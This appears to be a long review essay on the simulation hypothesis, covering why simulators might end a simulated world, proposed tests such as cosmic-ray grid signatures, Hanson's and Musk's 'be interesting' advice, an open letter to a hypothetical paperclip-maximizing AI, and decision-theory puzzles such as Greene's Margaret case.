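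Turchin and colleagues rank overload as the most probable cause of shutdown, and they worry that even ordinary computing could contribute to it. Their example is the Bitcoin network, which in 2019 performed about 10^23 operations per second that a simulator could not easily approximate. But on Bostrom's estimates, simulating the brains of everyone then alive would take roughly 10^24 to 10^27 operations per second, so Bitcoin would have added at most about 13% to the computation required. Both amounts are negligible for simulators with a planet-sized computer. If overload is a danger, it would come from simulations we run ourselves in the future.

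In 2025 Bostrom argued that simulators could prevent the explosion without ending everything. They could stop a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, or end it soon after it began to. He notes that ending a civilization need not mean ending the people in it. Unless base reality allows infinite computation, most civilizations would then be simulated and never run genuine simulations themselves.

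Greene had already raised a difficulty for the first option. Simulators could change the laws of physics so that our simulation computers fail, or change our psychology so that we no longer want to build them, but either change might ruin the simulation for research. Perhaps they could interfere less by letting our computers produce convincing output without simulating anyone. Even so, limiting our computing saves us only if the simulators want our history to continue past the point where we would exceed the limit. If they are interested only in the centuries before that, stopping the program would use fewer resources.

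### Lost research value

Greene thinks simulators might well be researchers studying what would have happened if history had gone differently. To find out what caused the First World War, they would simulate a very large number of histories with slightly different starting conditions and look for patterns. Someone who wanted to experience the war only as entertainment would need one simulation or a few. He concludes that we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in an entertainment one. This conclusion is uncertain, because a popular entertainment might have billions of customers who each want a private copy.

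Such researchers would not mind that our history differs from theirs, because they want to study those differences. A simulation would lose its value to them if it stopped showing how an unsimulated history could unfold. This would happen if the simulators interfered heavily, and Greene thinks it could also happen if the inhabitants discovered that they were simulated and the discovery changed the course of events. He makes an exception for simulations built to study how people react to that discovery.

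However, spoiling a run does not spoil the data already collected from it. Simulators studying how world wars affect political systems would still have their records of the wars. They would have reason to end the run because continuing it would use computing power and they would learn nothing more. The same is true of a run that has gone perfectly and answered its question. Avoiding whatever might spoil our simulation therefore protects us only while the research is unfinished, and we cannot tell whether it is. We can at most rule out some purposes. Simulators who only wanted to explain the outbreak of war in 1914, for example, would have had little reason to continue into the 2020s.

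### Moral objections

Simulators might also end a simulation because they think letting it continue is wrong. Saad reasons that shutdown would itself be a catastrophe, so simulators who ended our world on moral grounds would presumably be trying to prevent something else they consider terrible, such as suffering. If such simulators exist, extinction is more likely than we would otherwise think, but futures full of extreme suffering are less likely, because the simulators would cut them short.

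Turchin and colleagues think that if we are simulated, our simulators are probably more or less indifferent to human suffering, so they would not shut us down out of pity. Our world already contains a great deal of suffering, such as children dying of cancer, and Turchin and colleagues infer that benevolent simulators would not have created a world like ours. They mention a possible exception, in which benevolent simulators switch off people's experiences during the worst pain and leave them with false memories of it. But then there would be less suffering than there appears to be, and less reason to end the simulation.

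Simulators would therefore end a simulation for moral reasons only if they had tolerated plagues, slavery and two world wars but objected to something that hasn't happened yet. Turchin and colleagues suggest that the threshold might be a much larger population, more intense suffering or conscious computers. The simulators would also have to prefer ending the world to improving it, although they could presumably intervene in it. They might hold these views, but nothing we know about simulators suggests that they do.

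Moral objections could also arise for reasons unrelated to us. If an advanced society outlawed ancestor simulations after starting some, it would have to decide what to do with the people inside. It might end the simulations, or it might conclude that, having created these people, it had a duty to let them go on living.

### Looking for the grid

People could also trigger shutdown by discovering that they are simulated. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) proposed the best-known test for this in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*. They begin with a method physicists use to study the strong nuclear force, which acts between protons and neutrons. The method replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points, in simulated volumes only a few times wider than a proton. Beane and colleagues suppose that our universe is an early simulation of the same kind, scaled up enormously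 but designed to save computing power, and ask what evidence could reveal this.

On a cubic grid, a particle moving along an axis behaves differently from one moving diagonally. The difference is far too small to detect at everyday energies, but it becomes noticeable near the maximum energy the grid allows a particle to have. The finer the grid, the higher that maximum.

The most energetic particles Beane and colleagues consider are cosmic rays, which reach the Earth from space. Ordinary physics already predicts a limit on their energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that protons above about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts lose energy when they collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. If the simulators' grid were coarse enough to affect the limit as well, the highest-energy cosmic rays would arrive unevenly from different parts of the sky, in a pattern with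 the symmetry of a cube. Beane and colleagues calculate from the energies already observed that the grid points can be no more than about 10^-27 metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the points are much closer together than that, the collisions hide the grid completely.

So we would learn little from failing to find the pattern. Physicists know how to reduce the errors that a grid introduces, and Beane and colleagues concede that probably only the earliest universe simulations would lack such improvements. Bostrom adds that covering the visible universe with an even grid would waste an enormous amount of computing power.

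Turchin and colleagues describe another test, which an experimenter carried out in 2018. Cosmic radiation sometimes flips a bit in a computer's memory. If these flips came from radiation striking the simulators' hardware, moving our computers would not change the error rate. The experimenter put a computer in a shielded underground bunker and the error rate fell significantly, so the radiation responsible belongs to our own world. This rules out a simulation in which the simulators' hardware faults cause errors in our computers, though few people would have expected such a simulation.

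Greene argues that no experiment could show that we are not simulated, because the simulators could have programmed whatever we observe. Some physicists have claimed otherwise. In 2017 Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems by a standard method, and news reports treated this as proof that our world is real. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, so no computer could reproduce our universe, and it is "definitely not a simulation".

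Greene's answer to the 2017 claim works against both. Like Bostrom's reply to Vazza, it says that simulators need only reproduce what the inhabitants observe. All human measurements to date form a finite list of readings, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. A computer could therefore reproduce our evidence about the underlying physics even if no computer could simulate the physics itself.

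### Could a positive result be fatal?

Greene compares testing whether we live in a simulation to playing a round of Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun does not fire, you have only weak evidence that it is empty, and if it does, you are dead and cannot use the answer. Likewise, we would learn almost nothing from a negative result, while a positive one might spoil the simulators' research and lead them to end our world. The test is not worth running unless a positive result would bring some great benefit.

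Greene argues from a premise he considers deeply ingrained in scientific practice, that it is irrational to run an experiment unless it is extremely unlikely to destroy us. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that its particle collisions would produce dangerous black holes, but a safety study found no threat. Greene argues that if the study had found even a 0.001% chance of disaster, the work should have continued only if the expected rewards were extreme and the physicists could show that no safer research would bring similar benefits.

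Greene's premise is demanding because everyone's life is at stake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, a one in a million chance that a given test would reveal it if we are, and a one in ten chance that the simulators would respond by ending our world. The risk from the test is then two in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 160 lives, which is a lot for an experiment that will almost certainly find nothing. Greene does not define "exceedingly improbable", so it is unclear whether his premise rules out the test. The three probabilities are invented, and the main dispute is over how likely the simulators would be to end our world in response.

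The philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reject Greene's argument at several points, and Saad cites them for the view that becoming aware of the simulation is not dangerous. They first argue that if there are several levels of simulation, our simulators may well be simulated too, or suspect that they are. The simulators would then be very interested in what happens when a civilization discovers that it is simulated, and they might even end the simulations in which nobody seems likely to find out.

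Suppose instead that the simulators care only about how unsimulated worlds develop. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham think that a simulated society would develop in much the same way after discovering that it was simulated. People would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and a changing climate, and someone who wanted to be a social worker would still want to be one. Many religious people already believe that an intelligent being made the world, and they live much as others do. Even a large effect would not necessarily ruin the research. A faulty experiment could lead scientists in base reality to believe that they were simulated, so simulators might well want to know how a society reacts to such news.

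They add that if the mere possibility that simulators punish people for discovering the simulation is a reason not to look for evidence of it, then the mere possibility that simulators punish people for failing to discover it is a reason to look.

They seem too confident in their reply about ordinary life, because nobody has seen a civilization receive proof that it is simulated. Belief in a creator may be a poor guide to how people would react, since people have held such beliefs for millennia and built institutions around them. Still, their objections weaken the link Greene needs between discovery and shutdown. He has to suppose that simulators want to study only unsimulated histories, that the discovery would greatly change our history, and that simulators would not find the change interesting. His best remaining defence is that we could still run a postponed test later, but could not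 undo one that ended the simulation.

Bostrom agrees with Greene that if a test could give clear evidence of whether we live in a simulation, we should probably not run it. He is less worried in practice because he doubts we could design a test whose results simulators could not fake. He compares trying to "hack" the simulation to banging two rocks together in the hope of causing a nuclear explosion, which is foolish because it cannot work and would be more foolish if it could.

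Bostrom's point about faked results is also a reply to part of Greene's argument. Greene thinks that tampering with a research simulation tends to make it useless, so simulators might prefer to end it. But hiding a flaw would help keep the simulation useful. If a cosmic-ray detector is about to reveal the grid, correcting its readings keeps our history close to what it would have been in base reality. Simulators who noticed in time could easily save their research this way, and those who noticed late could still rewind. A discovery would lead them to end the simulation only if they could not make such a repair or did not think our run was worth the trouble.

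Greene's advice would also be hard to follow. Beane and colleagues derived their limits from cosmic-ray observations and precise particle measurements that physicists had made for other purposes. Any experiment that reaches a new energy or level of precision might reveal a flaw in a simulation, even if no one is looking for one. Avoiding every such experiment would rule out a lot of ordinary physics.

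### Why philosophy is thought to be safe

Greene and Bostrom both think it is safe to write about the simulation argument, even if discovering the truth by experiment is dangerous, because people in base reality can follow the argument equally well and will reach the same conclusions. Philosophers who discuss simulations therefore don't make a simulated history differ from an unsimulated one, and leaving them out might make it less accurate. An experiment could reveal a difference, because a grid in the cosmic rays would appear only in the simulated world.

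This reassurance covers simulators who want their simulation to resemble base reality, but not those who object to people knowing they are simulated for another reason, such as wanting naive players in a game. Turchin and colleagues quote Robin Hanson's suggestion that simulations tend to end when enough of the people in them become confident that they are simulated. If he is right, a persuasive enough argument could be as dangerous as an experiment.

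Turchin and colleagues take some comfort that, when they wrote, people had been discussing the subject for about 20 years without ill effect. They also recognize that this is weak evidence, because if simulators ended most worlds in which the subject came up, the only people left to consider the question would be those with more tolerant simulators, and they would all see a record of survival like ours. If we are simulated, we can infer from this record that our simulators did not end our world as soon as the argument appeared, but we can infer little about how they would react if most people came to believe it.

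### Would shutdown mean death?

If the simulators stop the computer and delete the data, everyone in the simulation presumably dies. But the simulators would have other options. Bostrom considers an afterlife in another simulation, or at another level of reality, a real possibility. Turchin and colleagues imagine benevolent AI systems running simulations to bring back the dead. When such a simulation ended, all its inhabitants would move on to an afterlife. Keeping them going would take some computing power, but much less than an explosion of nested simulations would, especially if the afterlife ran slowly.

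Greene discusses the hope that simulators would upload us to a paradise and finds it close to "speculative theology". He argues that we have no good evidence for it, though he does not claim it is false, and that a mere possibility of rescue does not make a dangerous experiment acceptable. A transfer might also be unwelcome. Saad observes that if somebody created our world, its moral defects suggest a flawed or indifferent creator, who might provide a bad afterlife.

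Turchin and colleagues also suggest that we might survive as copies. If ten simulations contain exact copies of you and the simulators end nine, one copy continues. Whether you have then survived depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have not settled. Greene considers the related argument that shutdown would be less bad than other kinds of extinction because similar beings would live on elsewhere. He replies that this may be equally true of extinction in base reality, since many cosmologists think the universe is infinite and contains many beings just like us. Few people regard that as a reason to care less about human extinction.

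Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) makes a more radical proposal. On his theory, what a person should expect to experience next depends only on the information that makes up their present state and a general rule for extending patterns, not on the physical or simulated world that seems to contain them. If so, switching off a computer need not end the experiences of the people simulated on it. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which uses the same framework, acknowledges that this prediction is counterintuitive and that nothing in physics or computer science establishes it independently. Anyone who does not already accept Müller's theory therefore has no reason to rely on this prediction.

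Saad considers a world on course for vast and lasting suffering, in which trying to bring about a shutdown might be the least bad choice, even if it killed everyone. He warns against acting on this too early. A passenger on a slowly leaking ship may be right that jumping overboard with a life vest is the best option so far, but still do better to wait in case somebody fixes the leak or a lifeboat turns up.

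### Guessing at motives

All these triggers depend on assumptions about what simulators want, and there is hardly any evidence about that. Greene, who calls his conclusions provisional, reasons from human practice, such as programmers stopping runaway programs and social scientists studying how history might have gone. Turchin and colleagues argue that aliens are more likely than our descendants to be simulating us, in which case human practice may be no guide. Bostrom finds it unclear how anyone could estimate whether our simulators resemble us, except by speculating about why they would create simulations.

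Critics often say Greene's argument is a version of Pascal's Wager, which holds that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Greene replies that his argument doesn't rely on infinite values. Pascal's reasoning fails if a different god might offer an infinite reward for the opposite behaviour, because any chance of an infinite reward is worth as much as any other. With finite values, the less likely possibility counts for less.

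To argue against testing whether we live in a simulation, Greene has to show that simulators who would end our world because we tested it are more common, or more easily provoked, than simulators who would end it because we did not. He can point to our own research habits, and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham can point to the curiosity of simulators who wonder whether they are simulated too. Neither is much evidence about beings nobody has observed. The clearest remaining argument for caution is that a postponed test can still be run later, but this argument is weak if the test is unlikely to reveal anything.

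## Would an interesting world be kept running for longer?

If simulators end simulations that no longer interest them, the people inside could try to hold the simulators' attention. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, worked out how they might do this. His idea has since become popular in a simpler form, that simulators keep interesting worlds running and so we should be interesting.

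### Hanson's advice

Hanson assumes that we should base decisions on an average over the worlds we might live in, weighted by their probability. If an act would have different consequences in a simulated world, and we care about those consequences, then any credence above zero that we are simulated should affect our choice at least slightly. He also assumes that people want the usual things, such as to live long, avoid pain, see others do the same, be well thought of and have influence.

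To take this average, we need some idea of what simulations are like. Hanson reasons by analogy from the ones people make today. He expects researchers to run some historical simulations, but thinks perhaps the vast majority would be made to tell stories and entertain. He offers the analogy only as a rough guide, because future simulations will differ from ours in ways we cannot foresee.

Hanson's advice also depends on simulators leaving out some detail. If every simulation reproduced all of human history in full, being simulated would matter only to people who want to influence or impress someone in base reality, and they could do so only through whoever was watching. But full detail requires a lot of computation. Engineers who simulate a vibrating aircraft wing use more detail where the wing bends more, and Hanson thinks historical simulations might vary in detail similarly.

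His main example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one person from the future can attend. The simulation lasts one night and at first contains only the people in the building and perhaps a few others visible from it. It may end early if the visitor gets bored, and if the visitor leaves to wander the city, the simulators may erase the other guests and create people for the streets instead. A simulated guest who knew this and wanted to live as long as possible would discourage anyone from leaving and make sure that everyone had a good time. The guest would have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would end before anyone retired and would not include Ethiopia.

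Nobody knows anything that specific about their own world. Hanson argues that we can still draw conclusions if the various simulations we might live in tend to give us reasons to shift our decisions in the same direction.

| What simulations may tend to be like | Hanson's advice |
|---|---|
| They end long before history does | Care less about the future and live more for today |
| Crude programs or old recordings stand in for distant people | Care less about how your acts affect the rest of the world |
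| They resemble the simulators' own past | Make your world look likely to become rich |
| They focus on turning points in history | Take part in pivotal events, and try to stop them from ending |
| They exist to entertain | Be dramatic |
| The simulators play famous people in them | Keep famous people happy, or at least interested |
| The simulators reward and punish the inhabitants | Live in ways they would praise |

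Tastes change, so Hanson recommends the features that good stories share across cultures. People could be funny, outrageous, violent, sexy, strange, pathetic or heroic. Even martyrdom might benefit the martyr, if it made their story so compelling that other simulators wanted to simulate them again.

The first two pieces of advice follow from simulations being short and incomplete, so they don't require us to influence the simulators. Their effect is modest at the credences discussed earlier. If you have 20% credence that you are simulated, and you think half of all such simulations end before you would retire, there is a 10% chance that your savings will be wasted for this reason. That might justify saving slightly less, but not stopping. With the same 20% credence, if you think half the people in a simulation like yours would have no experiences, there is a 10% chance that a given stranger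 has none, and that stranger's interests still deserve at least 90% of their usual weight.

The rest of the advice assumes that our behavior affects what simulators do, and this is the part that became popular.

### From advice to a theory of history

Tierney (2007), in the New York Times column *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, reduced Hanson's list to being as interesting as possible so that the designer keeps you around for the next simulation, whereas Hanson was mostly concerned with staying in the current one. Tierney also thought simulators' tastes might explain why the world contains so much evil. He compared them to the makers of games such as World of Warcraft, who include plagues and battles because peace is boring.

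The best-known recent advocate is Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* reports that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018 that anyone making a simulation would make it far more interesting than base reality, as people do with films and video games. By November 2025 he had added to this claim about which simulations people create a claim about which ones last. In an interview with Nikhil Kamath, which The Singju Post transcribed, he reasoned that people stop uninteresting simulations, so the interesting ones survive, and therefore the most interesting outcome is the most likely.

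Ten days later he turned this into advice in an interview with Katie Miller. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025), he compared our world to an alien Netflix series that continues only if its ratings are good. He said our one goal is to "keep it interesting", and begged the simulators not to delete us. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that simulators will keep paying the computing bill as long as we interest them. Patel joked that this was how Musk was keeping everyone alive.

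Musk supports the theory with examples from his own companies, but they fit it poorly. SpaceX discards the results of dull simulated rocket flights because its engineers learn nothing from them. Tesla looks for rare situations to simulate, such as two cars nearly colliding on a narrow, winding road in bad weather. Neither company keeps a simulation running for longer because it is interesting. A simulated near-collision is over in seconds, and the engineers then have little reason to continue.

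Television is a better analogy, because networks do renew popular series. But it also suggests we might not enjoy being renewed. Musk says the most interesting outcome is not the one the people inside the simulation would want, and points out that audiences eat popcorn while watching soldiers die in films about the First World War. He does not expect the simulators to want a catastrophe that kills everyone, because that would end the show.

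### Selection and influence

Musk's remarks combine two claims, which we can call selection and influence. Selection is the claim that if simulators keep only interesting runs, the people in surviving runs will find that their world has been interesting. Influence is the claim that people can make their run last longer by acting in interesting ways.

Simulators could select worlds for being interesting even if the inhabitants had no influence over whether their world was kept. Suppose the simulators judge how interesting a world is by its pattern of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, and they keep the worlds with the best patterns and end the others. Everyone in a surviving world would look back on an interesting geological history, but nothing they did would have helped them survive.

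Selection is also a weaker guide to the future than Musk suggests. Suppose ordinary causes give a crisis a 10% chance of a dramatic outcome. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 have the dramatic outcome and 900 have a dull one. If simulators then end half of the dull runs, 450 dull runs and 100 dramatic ones remain, so only 18% of the surviving runs have the dramatic outcome. For most surviving runs to have it, the simulators would have to end more than 800 of the dull runs, which is over 80% of all runs, at a single crisis. Anyone who believed in a rule that strict should think shutdown at the next crisis much more likely than a dramatic outcome.

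If simulators applied such a rule repeatedly, the survivors would see a history full of unlikely and dramatic events. Musk's examples include Donald Trump losing the presidency before winning it back, and AI companies whose names turned out to be ironic, such as OpenAI, which he calls closed. But he chose these examples after the fact. To show that drama occurs more often than chance would explain, he would also have to count the crises that ended quietly and the companies with unremarkable names.

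Bostrom describes a kind of selection among individual people. Simulators may be more interested in extraordinary people, and may run partial simulations in which only a few such people are conscious. Suppose base reality contains eight billion people, eight of them world-famous, and simulators run a million simulations that each contain one famous person and no other conscious inhabitant. There would then be a million simulated famous people and eight real ones, and every ordinary person would be real. By the indifference principle, famous people should be almost certain they are simulated.

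Bostrom calls the theory behind this sort of reasoning murky. Musk finds the conclusion appealing in his own case, and asked Miller whether she would think her life was real if she were in his position. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, denies that Musk's unusual success with SpaceX is evidence that he is in a simulation. Even if fame is evidence of being simulated, that is no reason to become famous, because fame cannot change whether one's world is simulated.

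### A thousand branches

People in a simulated world can influence its survival only if the simulators respond to what they do, and even then the value of that influence depends on how the simulators choose which worlds to keep. In a made-up example, simulators copy our world into 1,000 branches, let them run for a while, and keep the 100 that turn out most interesting. The people in each branch can give something up to try to be interesting, and a branch that does this is about three times as likely to survive as one that doesn't. The table gives the chance that your branch survives.

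| | No other branch makes the effort | Every other branch makes the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Your branch makes the effort | about 30% | 10% |
| Your branch does not | 10% | about 3% |

A causal decision theorist takes the other branches' behavior as fixed. In both columns the effort roughly triples your chance of survival, so on this view you should make it unless the burden is too great. But the branches began as copies of one world, and the people in them reason alike. If you expect your choice to be perfectly correlated with theirs, your chance of survival is 10% whether or not you make the effort. For an evidential decision theorist, the effort is therefore a burden with no benefit. The case has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, but with a thousand players.

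If the correlation is weaker, the effort regains some of its benefit. For example, if 90% of the branches make the same choice as your branch, your chance of survival is about 10.7% with the effort and 8.3% without it.

The causal argument also assumes that you care more about your own branch than about the others. Exactly 100 branches survive whatever anyone does, so improving your chances lowers those of people just like you in other branches. Someone who cares equally about everyone in all the branches has no reason to make the effort under either decision theory.

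These results depend on the simulators ranking the branches against one another. They might instead keep every branch that reaches a fixed standard. If a branch has a 30% chance of reaching it with effort and 10% without, universal effort would raise the expected number of survivors from 100 to 300. Your own branch's gain would then be a reason to make the effort under both theories, and the correlation would give an evidential decision theorist who cares about the other branches a further reason. Simulators short of computing power have a reason to rank branches, while those who stop watching when bored might use a fixed standard. We don't know which kind we would have, if either.

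The survivors could also easily misread their own history. If every branch makes the effort, the people in the 100 surviving branches will remember making it and may think it saved them, even though people made the same effort in the 900 branches that the simulators ended.

### How large could the effect be?

Bostrom considers Hanson's points weak. He says they may well be sound on their own, but that other considerations partly cancel or outweigh them. He thinks the simulation hypothesis may have many subtle implications for how to live, but currently no very radical ones.

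He does not list the opposing considerations, but some appear in Hanson's own advice. People who live more for today will save and invest less, which makes their world look less likely to become rich. People who care less about others may find it hard to live lives that a moral simulator would praise. Taking part in a pivotal event may attract the simulators' attention, but Hanson warns that the simulation might end soon after the event does.

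Simulators may also dislike drama. If they are researchers of the kind Greene describes, people who stage events to interest them will spoil the data.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that you are simulated and, if you are, a 5% chance that your simulators reward drama and a 4% chance that they punish it. Otherwise they don't respond. Suppose also that acting dramatically raises your chance of survival by one percentage point if they reward drama and lowers it by one point if they punish it. The possibility of reward adds 0.2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.01 percentage points to your overall chance of survival, and the possibility of punishment subtracts 0.2 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.008. The net gain is 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000.

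For one person deciding how to live, ordinary risks easily outweigh this. If a stunt had a one in 10,000 chance of killing you, that risk would be five times as large as the stunt's benefit to your survival. One person in eight billion is also unlikely to change the simulators' plans by as much as the one point assumed here.

If a whole society could improve everyone's chance of survival by the same 0.002 percentage points, the expected gain among eight billion people would be 160,000 lives, which is too many to dismiss. But the gain exists only because 5% is more than 4%. If the two figures were swapped, drama would produce an expected loss of 160,000 lives. Nobody has evidence about simulators that could settle which figure should be larger.

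The harms are much easier to predict. A war might hold an alien audience's attention, but it would certainly kill people, and at 20% credence there is an 80% chance that no audience exists. In his reply to Musk, Mowshowitz argues that we should act as if we were not simulated, because most of the value of our decisions lies in unsimulated worlds, and our decisions in simulated and unsimulated worlds are highly correlated. On this view, someone who causes trouble to amuse simulators should expect people like them in base reality to cause the same trouble with no simulators to amuse.

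### The comparison with Pascal's Wager

Trying to please beings we have never observed, in the hope that they will let us live, looks a lot like Pascal's Wager. Greene defends his own argument about dangerous experiments against this comparison. He says Hanson's paper is closer to the Wager because it focuses on what simulators would find pleasing, but he thinks Hanson's argument still differs significantly because it does not appeal to infinite rewards.

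Greene goes through the main objections to Pascal to show why this matters. One is that a person who gives zero probability to God's existence has no reason to believe, even if the reward is infinite. Someone who gives zero probability to being simulated can likewise ignore Hanson, but few people who have considered the simulation argument are that certain. Another objection is that infinite utility makes no sense or makes Pascal's reasoning invalid, a problem that does not arise with finite utilities.

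Critics also object that God may not reward people who believe only because they have calculated that belief will benefit them. Like the possibility of rival gods, this objection defeats the Wager only when the rewards are infinite. Greene concludes that there is nothing wrong in principle with a finite version of the Wager whose probabilities are supported by reasons. The remaining disagreement is an ordinary one about how probable the outcomes are and how much they matter.

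This defence seems right, but it helps Hanson only a little. He expects simulators to reward drama because people today enjoy dramatic stories. This is some evidence, but there is also a case that simulators would punish drama, and the net effect depends on a small difference between two guesses. As with calculated belief, simulators who can read their inhabitants' minds might also find people who act dramatically only to avoid shutdown less entertaining than sincere people.

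### A letter to the simulators

Miller and Turchin's *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* (2025) is an open letter to a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. They think such an AI may be simulating us to learn what kinds of superintelligence civilizations like ours create. The AI would not care about us for our own sake, so they argue that keeping us alive and making us more intelligent would help it make paperclips.

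Miller and Turchin suggest several ways humans could be useful to the maximizer. Humans might notice mistakes that it overlooks, because even very capable systems have blind spots. Researchers found that adding one or two meaningless stones to the board could make superhuman Go systems like AlphaZero blunder. Humans could also search for weaknesses in the maximizer's plans before a real enemy found them, and give it practice in negotiating before it met alien civilizations. Miller and Turchin present their own letter as a small sign of human ability, since they have worked out who might be running the simulation.

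Other arguments concern how third parties might treat the maximizer. If it is simulated too, its own simulators may judge it by how it treats us. Alien superintelligences that protect their creators may judge it the same way. Miller and Turchin also propose a trade in which humans in an unsimulated world make some paperclips because they predict that the maximizer will treat its simulated humans well.

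They add that continuing the simulation would take almost no resources, given how much the maximizer has already put into it. This is one of their weaker arguments, because past investment is not a reason to invest more. A maximizer would compare continuing the simulation with the paperclips it could make from the same resources. The offers of work have a similar problem, since an AI able to upgrade human minds could probably design better critics and negotiators from scratch, without simulating a planet.

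If the maximizer decides to shut the simulation down anyway, Miller and Turchin ask it to make the end painless. They also ask it to reveal its goals before the shutdown and to improve their minds long enough for them to write a better appeal. In the meantime, they would welcome a discreet sign that they are right, such as a large boost to their wealth, health or intelligence.

One reader doubted the premise but enjoyed the letter's audacity. Another asked whether a superintelligence capable of running such simulations could fail to think of these arguments itself. This reader had always assumed it would think of them, and so had never written them down. One author replied that the maximizer might run trillions upon trillions of simulations and ignore almost all the details, so a letter could slightly raise the odds that it noticed. But the letter also acknowledges that the maximizer may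 receive a steady stream of similar petitions. If most civilizations in our position write one, ours does little to distinguish us, and it can help only if the maximizer is willing to treat all the petitioners better.

In a further reply, the reader raised a difficulty with the favors Miller and Turchin request. If the maximizer runs the simulation to answer a question about the real world, it can intervene only where the effects would be historically insignificant, in places that scientists and journalists will never document. The reader asked whether the petitioners would be willing to live in such places, or to give up their new gifts whenever they left them. This objection applies to the requests for wealth and greater intelligence, but not to the request for more time, which the maximizer could grant without changing anything inside the simulation. If it had already answered its question,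 though, it would need another reason to keep the simulation running.

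## Does choosing to run simulations show that we live in one?

Drama and letters can help only if simulators notice them. A civilization able to run ancestor simulations might also learn about its situation from its own decision whether to run them, since that decision might be evidence of how common simulated worlds are. In a 2006 article that Greene quotes, Bostrom wrote that if we ever reached the point of starting ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have very strong reason to reject his first two claims, and only the third would remain.

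If simulators end simulations whose inhabitants start running their own, then choosing to run simulations is also evidence that running them is dangerous.

### Margaret's program

Greene imagines a computer scientist called Margaret who is writing a program that will simulate her past life millions of times, with different starting conditions and chance events. Each simulation takes a few seconds to run, and the Margaret inside cannot tell it from base reality. To stop simulations from nesting without limit, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run the program. Every other simulated Margaret lives out a natural lifespan.

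Margaret has now finished the program and would find its results very rewarding. But if she is simulated, choosing to run it will kill her. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Margaret is in base reality | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | -1 |
| She refrains | 0 | 0 |

Greene deliberately assumes that the program's results would be as good as death is bad, which favors running it more than is realistic. If refraining is right even with these payoffs, it is certainly right with realistic ones.

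Once Margaret has finished the program, she can infer that the Margaret in base reality finished it too. Either she is that Margaret, or she is simulated and the program that simulates her must exist. The only uncertainty left is whether the Margaret in base reality ran it. Margaret's own decision is relevant to this because it is a correlated choice. The simulated Margarets reason as she does, and fear of being simulated is as good a reason not to run the program in base reality as it is in a simulation.

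For an evidential decision theorist, everything depends on r, the chance that Margaret is simulated given that she runs the program. Running it brings -1 with probability r and 1 with probability 1 - r, so its expected utility is

(1 - r) - r = 1 - 2r

Refraining is worth 0 either way, so she should refrain if r is above one half. Suppose the program runs only nine simulations and all the Margarets choose alike. If she runs it, she is one of ten Margarets who do, and nine of them are simulated. Then r is 0.9, and running the program is worth 1 - 1.8 = -0.8. With millions of simulations, running it is worth almost -1.

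The Margarets do not have to choose exactly alike. If the Margaret in base reality runs the program and a fraction c of the nine simulated Margarets do too, then r = 9c / (9c + 1). This is above one half as long as more than one in nine of the simulated Margarets run it. With a million simulations, the threshold falls to one in a million.

### Why causal decision theory wavers

A causal decision theorist considers what running the program would cause. Running it would end Margaret's life if she is simulated and give her the results if she is in base reality. With these payoffs, she should run it if her credence that she is simulated is below one half.

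But that credence depends on what she expects to do. In the example with nine simulations, all the Margarets choose alike, so if she refrains, nobody has run the program and she is certainly in base reality. If she runs it, there is a 90% chance that she is simulated. Her credence that she is simulated is therefore 0.9 times her credence that she will run the program.

| Credence that she will run it | Credence that she is simulated | Causal expected utility of running it |
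|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 81% | -0.62 |

If Margaret is fairly sure that she won't run the program, running it looks safe and attractive. As she becomes more inclined to run it, she becomes more confident that she is simulated, and running it starts to look deadly. If she then decides against it, running it looks safe again. Running it and refraining are equally good only when she thinks there is a five in nine chance (about 56%) that she will run it.

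Greene points out that Margaret's problem can have the same structure as the philosopher Andy Egan's 2007 Psychopath Button case, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If he starts out fairly sure that he is not a psychopath, he should press it according to causal decision theory, even though pressing it would be strong evidence that he is about to die.

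Egan considers this advice plainly wrong and offers the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Ralph Wedgwood has proposed a replacement theory, partly to handle this case. Rachael Briggs agrees with both that Paul should not press the button, but argues that Wedgwood's theory has serious problems.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce defend causal decision theory by arguing that Paul should take account of what he learns as he deliberates. If he notices he is inclined to press the button, he should become more confident that he is a psychopath and reconsider. Greene expects them to treat Margaret the same way. Her deliberation would go back and forth, and causal decision theory would recommend neither running the program nor refraining. Even if she settled at the 56% balance point, both options would be worth 0, so the theory would give her no reason to prefer either.

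More realistic payoffs change the point at which the two options are equally good, but there is still such a point. If death is a thousand times as bad as the results are good, the options are equal when Margaret thinks there is about a 1 in 900 chance that she will run the program. Running it would look attractive only if she were almost certain that she wouldn't.

Greene doubts the defense because of what it implies in other cases. In one puzzle, you must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted your choice and is waiting in the city you will pick. Arif Ahmed shows that Arntzenius and Joyce's approach implies you should not let a randomizing device choose for you, even if half the people who use it survive. Greene sides with Egan and considers it intuitively irrational for Margaret to run the program.

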